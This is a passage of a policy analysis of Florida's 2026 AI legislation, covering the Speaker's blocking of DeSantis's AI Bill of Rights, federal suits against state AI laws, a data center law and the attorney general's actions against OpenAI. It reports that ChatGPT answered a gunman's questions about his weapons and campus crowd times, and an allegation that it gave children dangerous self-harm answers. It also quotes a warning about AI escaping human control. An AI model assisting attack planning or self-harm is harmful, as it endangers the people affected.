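The Justice Department first challenged a state AI law in court when it joined a lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. The law required companies to take reasonable care that AI used for decisions such as hiring and mortgage lending did not discriminate against protected groups. Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, raising six constitutional claims, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The federal government joined on 24 April. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) notes that the department did not answer when asked whether the case was part of the review of state laws that the order had started.

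The government based its argument on equal protection, the constitutional rule that limits how a state may treat people differently by race or sex. That rule does not bind private companies, so the government had to argue that Colorado was forcing them to discriminate. It reasoned that a company that is liable when its AI produces different results for different groups will adjust the system with those groups in mind. The law also exempted efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", which the government saw as permission to discriminate in one direction. Brett Shumate, head of the Justice Department's Civil Division, also repeated Trump's complaint about false results.

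No court has ruled on this argument. In the latest substantive order, on 27 April, a magistrate judge granted a pause that both sides had requested. Colorado may not investigate or penalize violations of the law that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The same applies to any replacement law passed in the same legislative session. xAI does not have to file its request until 28 days after Colorado finishes writing the regulations, and the docket showed no such filing by mid-November.

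Meanwhile, Colorado replaced its AI law. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower statute focused on transparency and consumer rights, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) thinks the change may make some or all of xAI's claims moot. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the state had scheduled a hearing on the new regulations for 26 October, with enforcement still suspended.

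The administration and xAI got a freeze on enforcement without having to prove anything. But Polis, a Democrat, had supported the ten-year moratorium in Congress and was not a strong defender of the original law, so the lawsuit should not be credited with the repeal.

The Justice Department would have had a harder time challenging Florida's SB 482 than Colorado's law. It joined the Colorado case under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which lets it intervene in an equal protection suit that the attorney general certifies as important. SB 482 has no rule on algorithmic discrimination, so the department could not easily have used the same argument, or the same way into court, against Florida.

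A Minnesota case is closer to what Florida might have faced. xAI sued in July over a ban on AI tools that add realistic nudity to a person's image, arguing that it violates the First Amendment, and the Justice Department filed in support of xAI (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September the judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue. The judge did not discuss whether the ban was constitutional, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, and xAI appealed. The filing suggests that the Justice Department may oppose a state AI law even if the law is meant to protect people.

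### Broadband money

The order's most concrete funding threat is to withhold about $21 billion left over in BEAD, the federal broadband program. In *The AI Preemption Executive Order’s BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles*, McGrail (2026) argues that the Commerce Department cannot lawfully do this over a state's AI laws. McGrail works for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which is not neutral, but his argument rests on the wording of the statute.

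Congress divided the broadband money among the states by a formula based on how many homes and businesses lack good internet service. Before approving a state's spending plan, the Commerce Department must find that "the use of funds proposed" is in the public interest and serves the program's purposes. The administration seems to reason that AI increases demand for fast internet, so a state that burdens AI undermines the program. McGrail replies that the department's power to judge what a state plans to buy doesn't extend to the state's other laws. By the administration's reasoning, the department could also punish a state for its cryptocurrency rules, since cryptocurrency needs the internet too. The Supreme Court requires Congress to state grant conditions unambiguously, and the broadband statute never mentions AI.

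A state would have a weaker case if it argued coercion. The funding threat that the Court struck down as coercive in 2012 put more than 10 percent of a state's budget at risk. McGrail puts the broadband money at 2 to 3 percent of a year's spending even for the states that depend on it most.

A state could lose in court even if it had the better argument. The broadband statute sends challenges to a single court in Washington and requires it to uphold the department's decisions unless they involved corruption, fraud or similar misconduct, so a judge might never decide whether the AI condition is legal.

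The department had not carried out the threat. In March it postponed its guidance on the leftover money, according to Community Networks' *BEAD ‘Non-Deployment’ Fund Guidance A No Show, Creating More Delays*. The industry blog POTs and PANs' *New BEAD* later complained that the department had released only a tiny portion, for building more networks, and still had not told states how they could use the rest. Florida legislators therefore could not have known how much money a vote for SB 482 put at risk.

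### Which provisions the exemptions would cover

DeSantis said that Florida's plans were "very consistent" with the order, and Leek said that his bill's protections were "in line with what Trump wants". They were right about part of the bill. The order's exemptions limit only what the White House may ask Congress to preempt, but they are the best guide to which state laws Trump would tolerate.

The companion chatbot rules fit the exemption for child safety. The ban on buying AI from foreign-owned companies fits the exemption for a state's own purchase and use of AI, at least when the buyer is a state agency. The school rules probably qualify too, as child protection or, in public schools, as government use of AI.

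The bot notice, the data rule and the likeness rule protect adults as well as children, and none of the named exemptions covers them. They could survive preemption only if the White House added them under "other topics". The notice is most at risk, because the order told the Commerce Department to look for laws that compel companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Trump's main complaint about Colorado's law was that it would make models alter truthful answers, which SB 482 does not require.

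Even the child-safety exemption covers only "otherwise lawful" state laws, so it would not protect a parental-consent requirement for chatbot accounts if a court found that the requirement violated the First Amendment.

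## What happened to the bill in the Florida Legislature

The Florida Senate passed DeSantis's AI Bill of Rights twice in 2026, by 35 votes to 2 and then by 37 to 1. The Florida House never held a hearing on it. Republicans controlled both chambers and the governor's office, so the bill failed because Republicans disagreed with each other, and mostly because House Speaker Daniel Perez did not want it.

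### The regular session

Tom Leek filed SB 482 on 22 December 2025, and it moved through the Senate without trouble. The Commerce and Tourism Committee approved it 10 to 0 on 21 January and the Appropriations Committee 18 to 0 on 18 February, according to the Florida Senate's *CS/SB 482* (2026). On 4 March, senators adopted two amendments and passed the bill. One of the amendments added a 45-day period in which a company could fix a violation, according to *DeSantis' AI Bill of Rights clears Senate* (Caputo, 2026).

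The only votes against the bill came from two Republicans, Don Gaetz and Erin Grall. Grall thought the bill was too weak. It let parents opt their children out of AI teaching tools at school, but her failed amendment would have made schools get a parent's permission first (Central Florida Public Media, *Senate approves House-obstructed 'AI Bill of Rights'*, 2026).

In the House, Republican Alex Rizo filed a companion bill, HB 1395, on 9 January. The Florida Senate's *HB 1395* (2026) lists four committees that would have had to consider it, beginning with the Information Technology Budget & Policy Subcommittee, which never took it up. Rizo said in February that the bill lacked Perez's support, according to Local 10's *AI bill on child safety stalls in Florida House* (2026). As speaker, Perez decided which committees received a bill and what reached the floor. Leek's bill reached the House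 on 5 March and sat in "Messages", where measures from the other chamber wait for the House to act. Both bills died when the session ended on 13 March.

### The special session

DeSantis had already called a special session for April to redraw Florida's congressional districts. On 15 April he added AI to its agenda, along with a "medical freedom" bill on vaccines, and moved the opening to 28 April. In his proclamation (Executive Office of the Governor of Florida, 2026), he asked for an AI Bill of Rights and for public records exemptions covering investigations of AI harms. Under the state constitution, legislators in a special session may take up only the subjects the governor lists, unless two-thirds of each chamber agree to add another. The governor can't make them vote on the subjects he lists.

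So DeSantis tried to make it politically riskier for House members to refuse. At a press conference in Jacksonville on 22 April, he predicted that voters would ask them, "Why are you siding with big tech against the people of this state?" An hour before the session opened, he released a 30-second video that called AI billionaires "the new digital Epsteins", after the convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and asked whether lawmakers would vote for them.

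DeSantis's push failed in the House. Within minutes of opening the chamber on 28 April, Perez said members would vote on the congressional map and go home. He told them there had been "no bills filed on these policies" before the session and "consequently, we will not be taking up those issues." The Miami Herald's *GOP-led Florida House plays hardball with DeSantis on AI, medical freedom* calls the move one of the clearest rebukes the House had given the governor.

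Perez's statement about the missing bills was true only of the House. Republican senator Jason Brodeur had filed the Senate's new version, SB 2-D, four days earlier. The Senate passed it at 12:22 pm, about two hours after Perez announced that the House would ignore it. The Florida Senate (2026) recorded 37 votes in favor and one against, with two senators excused, including Leek. Gaetz had switched to yes, which left Grall as the only no vote. WLRN's *Florida Speaker kills DeSantis' AI regulation, vaccine repeal bills* (2026) reports that she objected again to the opt-out for school tools and to the lack of a private right to sue. The bill the Senate passed in March did let children sue companion chatbot platforms, so her second objection applies better to the bot notice and the data rule.

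The House received SB 2-D that day and sent it to the subcommittee that had held Rizo's bill. The bill died there on 29 April, according to the Florida Senate's *SB 2-D* (2026). The House therefore had an AI bill it could have voted on, with most of the session left. DeSantis complained that "not a single Republican House member could even be bothered to file a bill". Brodeur thought the proposal was "probably dead" for now.

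### Perez's reasons

Perez mainly argued that AI is a federal matter. In February he told reporters that the federal government had "first dibs" and that he had "massive concerns with the state's ability to deal with anything in tech". On 4 March he said that the White House and the Florida House were "on the same page". On 19 April he argued in a television interview that nothing in Trump's order or the proposed federal legislation gave states a mandate to have "50 different proposals on artificial intelligence" (quoted in Caputo 2026, *Florida's 'AI Bill of Rights'*). This last argument is weak because a state does not need a mandate from Washington to pass a law.

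On 28 April he said that AI was "bigger than just one state", but added that if Congress failed to pass something, "ultimately the state's got to do what we have to do". He indicated that Sam Garrison, the Republican due to succeed him as speaker in November, would take up the issue in that case.

There is good evidence that Perez believed this. Before Trump signed the December order, Perez had scheduled the House's AI hearings for discussion only, and his spokeswoman, Amelia Angleton, said in February that states "should not interfere" with Trump's ability to lead on AI. But deference to Trump does not fully explain what the House did. The order's exemptions cover state laws on both child safety and data centers, and the House passed a data center bill 92 to 16 in the same session. If Perez had wanted only to stay within Trump's policy, he could have cut SB 482 down to its chatbot rules,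 much as the sponsor of the Tennessee bill did in April at the White House's suggestion.

### Other explanations for the refusal

The Daily Signal, citing unnamed sources, reported in February that the White House had contacted Perez and his staff about opposing the bill. Asked about the report, a White House official said that the administration supports AI regulation that protects minors and that "any reporting otherwise is fatally flawed". The official disputed the suggestion that the White House was against protecting children, but did not clearly deny that anyone had contacted Perez. Later Florida Phoenix articles also mention the contact, but the first credits The Daily Signal, so they may not be independent confirmation.

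The contact is plausible, because the White House had written to the leader of the Utah Senate the same month to oppose a bill there. It is much less clear that the contact changed anything in Florida. A source close to the House leadership told The Daily Signal that Perez opposed the bill before he heard from the White House. That source had a reason to make the speaker look independent, but Perez's conduct in November and December supports the claim. At most, the White House probably made him less willing to compromise.

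Perez and DeSantis had also been feuding since Perez became speaker. For years the House had given DeSantis most of what he wanted, and Perez set out to show that it no longer would. On 28 April he rejected the AI bill and the vaccine bill in the same announcement, although the vaccine bill had nothing to do with federal preemption. He said he rejected the vaccine bill because he was "uncomfortable" with loosening school immunization requirements. Relations between the House and the Senate were so bad in March that budget talks had hardly progressed, and Caputo counts SB 482 among the measures that failed as a result.

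The feud cannot fully explain the House's handling of the AI bill either, because Perez took up the redistricting that DeSantis had asked for. The new map was likely to give Republicans four more seats in Congress, so it served the national party as well as the governor. The AI bill offered House Republicans no such benefit and would have put them at odds with Trump. Nobody has produced a statement in which Perez links the AI bill to the feud, but the link is a reasonable inference from how the House treated the governor's other priorities.

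The evidence that industry money stopped the bill is weaker. *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can raise and spend unlimited amounts) backed by Andreessen Horowitz, endorsed Perez in the week before the special session. By then he had been blocking the bill for three months, so the endorsement looks more like a reward than a cause, unless he had expected it all along, and there is no evidence of that. Industry money also did not reliably buy agreement. A large pro-AI super PAC gave $5 million in March to support Byron Donalds, the Republican favored to succeed DeSantis, but by June Donalds was calling for state AI rules.

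Perez's explanation is therefore the best documented, and it was probably sincere. But a speaker on better terms with the governor might have held the same view and still allowed a hearing or negotiated a narrower bill.

### The data center law

DeSantis did get part of his AI agenda passed. On 7 May he signed SB 484, which regulates large data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI models run on. The Senate had passed it 31 to 6, according to The Capitolist's *DeSantis signs legislation imposing regulations on data centers, large power users* (2026). Most of the law took effect on 1 July.

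A new data center can require power plants and transmission lines that a utility would normally pay for by charging all of its customers. SB 484's central rule requires utilities to write special rates and service terms for very large users so that each "bears its own full cost of service" (law quoted in WUSF, 2026), including the cost of connecting to the grid and of any extra generation. Utilities had until 1 October to file the new rates with the Florida Public Service Commission, the state's utility regulator.

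SB 484 also confirms that cities and counties may refuse to allow data centers. DeSantis wanted to ban local governments from signing nondisclosure agreements with developers, which keep residents from learning about a project. Senators removed that ban on the last day of the regular session, Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Divide Florida Republicans and Trump Administration* (2026) reports. The final law lets cities and counties keep a proposal secret for up to 12 months, by which time the plans may be well advanced. DeSantis signed it anyway and said, "I think it'll make a difference", according to Route Fifty's *Florida has a new law regulating AI data centers* (2026).

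Republicans found it easier to agree on this bill than on SB 482. Trump had promoted a pledge by large technology companies to supply their own electricity, so a Florida Republican could vote to make data centers cover their own costs without defying him. The bill also dealt with land and power lines, which states have long regulated. Leek told Bloomberg Government that location is "a very state specific thing", although he thought a national standard might suit other aspects of how data centers operate.

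Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry trade group, said before the signing that DeSantis wanted to make it "nearly impossible to build a data center in Florida". The law is much less restrictive than that, but a county can use it to keep data centers out.

### The attorney general's cases against OpenAI

Florida also pursued an AI company in court under existing laws. In April, days before the special session, Attorney General James Uthmeier announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Minutes before he opened fire, the gunman had exchanged messages with ChatGPT, which answered questions about how his guns worked and when the campus was busiest, according to Route Fifty's *DeSantis pressures House to pass AI Bill of Rights, references FSU shooting*. DeSantis, who had appointed Uthmeier, cited the case as a reason to pass the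 bill. The case was not a good fit, since the gunman was a 20-year-old asking factual questions, not a child attached to a companion chatbot.

On 1 June Uthmeier filed a civil lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman, the first by any state against the company. He alleges that they "knowingly released and aggressively marketed ChatGPT" while hiding serious risks, and that the chatbot gave children dangerous answers about self-harm and violence (Latin Times, *Trump's Pick for Florida Governor Byron Donalds Breaks With Him on AI*, 2026).

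On 8 September, Uthmeier also asked for new legislation that would impose criminal penalties on corporations whose chatbots engage in criminal activity (Perry, 2026, *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*). SB 482 had provided only for civil penalties and damages.

Around the start of October, Uthmeier went further and sought to stop OpenAI from developing its AI products until a court finds them safe. Derek Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, said in CBS News' *Can states try to regulate AI technology?* (2026) that the attorney general has "broad legal standing" under the state's consumer protection statutes. Standing lets Uthmeier bring a case, but to stop a company's development work everywhere, he would also have to persuade a judge that such a broad order is a proper remedy for harm to consumers in Florida.

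An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had paused training of its most capable models and would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, CBS News reported. The spokesperson also said OpenAI was committed to working with Florida and other states on safety.

Uthmeier's request comes closer than anything in SB 482 to the power to "pull the plug" that DeSantis called for in March. It also shows a gap in the administration's preemption plans. Both the 2025 moratorium and the June 2026 House draft would have left general consumer protection laws in place. Uthmeier is using such a law to seek an order that would affect the development of AI models far more than the reporting duties in California or New York do. If a court granted the order, the White House and the industry would have a strong reason to ask Congress for broader preemption.

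### The 2026 election and the new speaker

Donalds, a US representative with Trump's endorsement, sided with DeSantis on preemption on the day Uthmeier sued OpenAI. He called it a "slight disagreement" with Trump and said "the states do need to lead when it comes to setting a regulatory framework". He explained that "it's so difficult getting good policy through" Congress. He did not commit to the AI Bill of Rights, and a governor could support state rules much lighter than those in SB 482.

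Donalds narrowly kept the governorship for Republicans in November, and Democrats gained enough seats in the state House for a caucus of 50, their largest in decades, according to Focal News' *Florida Legislature Opens New Term With Affordability and AI Warnings* (2026). DeSantis blamed Republican losses partly on the party's neglect of AI, while Focal News attributes the Democratic gains to the rising cost of living. The two explanations overlap for voters who blame data centers for their electricity bills, but it would be hard to show that many Floridians voted on chatbot rules.

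Garrison, who had stood beside Perez at the press conference after the April refusal, became speaker on 17 November and used his first speech to urge the House to treat AI as an urgent danger. He warned of AI systems that improve themselves so quickly that people can no longer understand or control them, and said many in the technology industry expect this within a year or two. "This is not science fiction," he told members. "Are we AI's tool or is it ours?" *Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term* (Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan, 2026) contrasts the speech with the House's two years of deferring to the federal government.

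The change may be due as much to Congress's inaction as to the new speaker. Perez had said in April that Florida would have to act if Congress did not, and by December Congress had not. Garrison had already predicted in January that AI would probably be "the biggest area of tension" in the 2026 session apart from property taxes, according to Jacksonville Today's *Rep. Garrison predicts AI debate as legislative session begins* (2026).

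His first concrete step was to create an Advanced Technology & Digital Security Committee, which will study AI and oversee the state's own technology services. The committee would be an obvious place for a new AI bill to get a hearing. The bill would probably find support in the Senate, whose new president, Jim Boyd, voted for SB 2-D in April, although he named affordability as a top priority. The House Democratic leader, Christine Hunschofsky, sponsored her own AI bill in 2026, but it died in a House subcommittee.

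Passing SB 482 again would do little about the danger Garrison described, because the bill does not address self-improving systems. A bill that addressed them would have to put duties on the companies that build frontier models, as Utah's HB 286 would have done, and the White House has resisted state duties of that kind most. Florida's next regular session begins in March 2027, two months after DeSantis leaves office, so any bill the Legislature passes then will go to Donalds.
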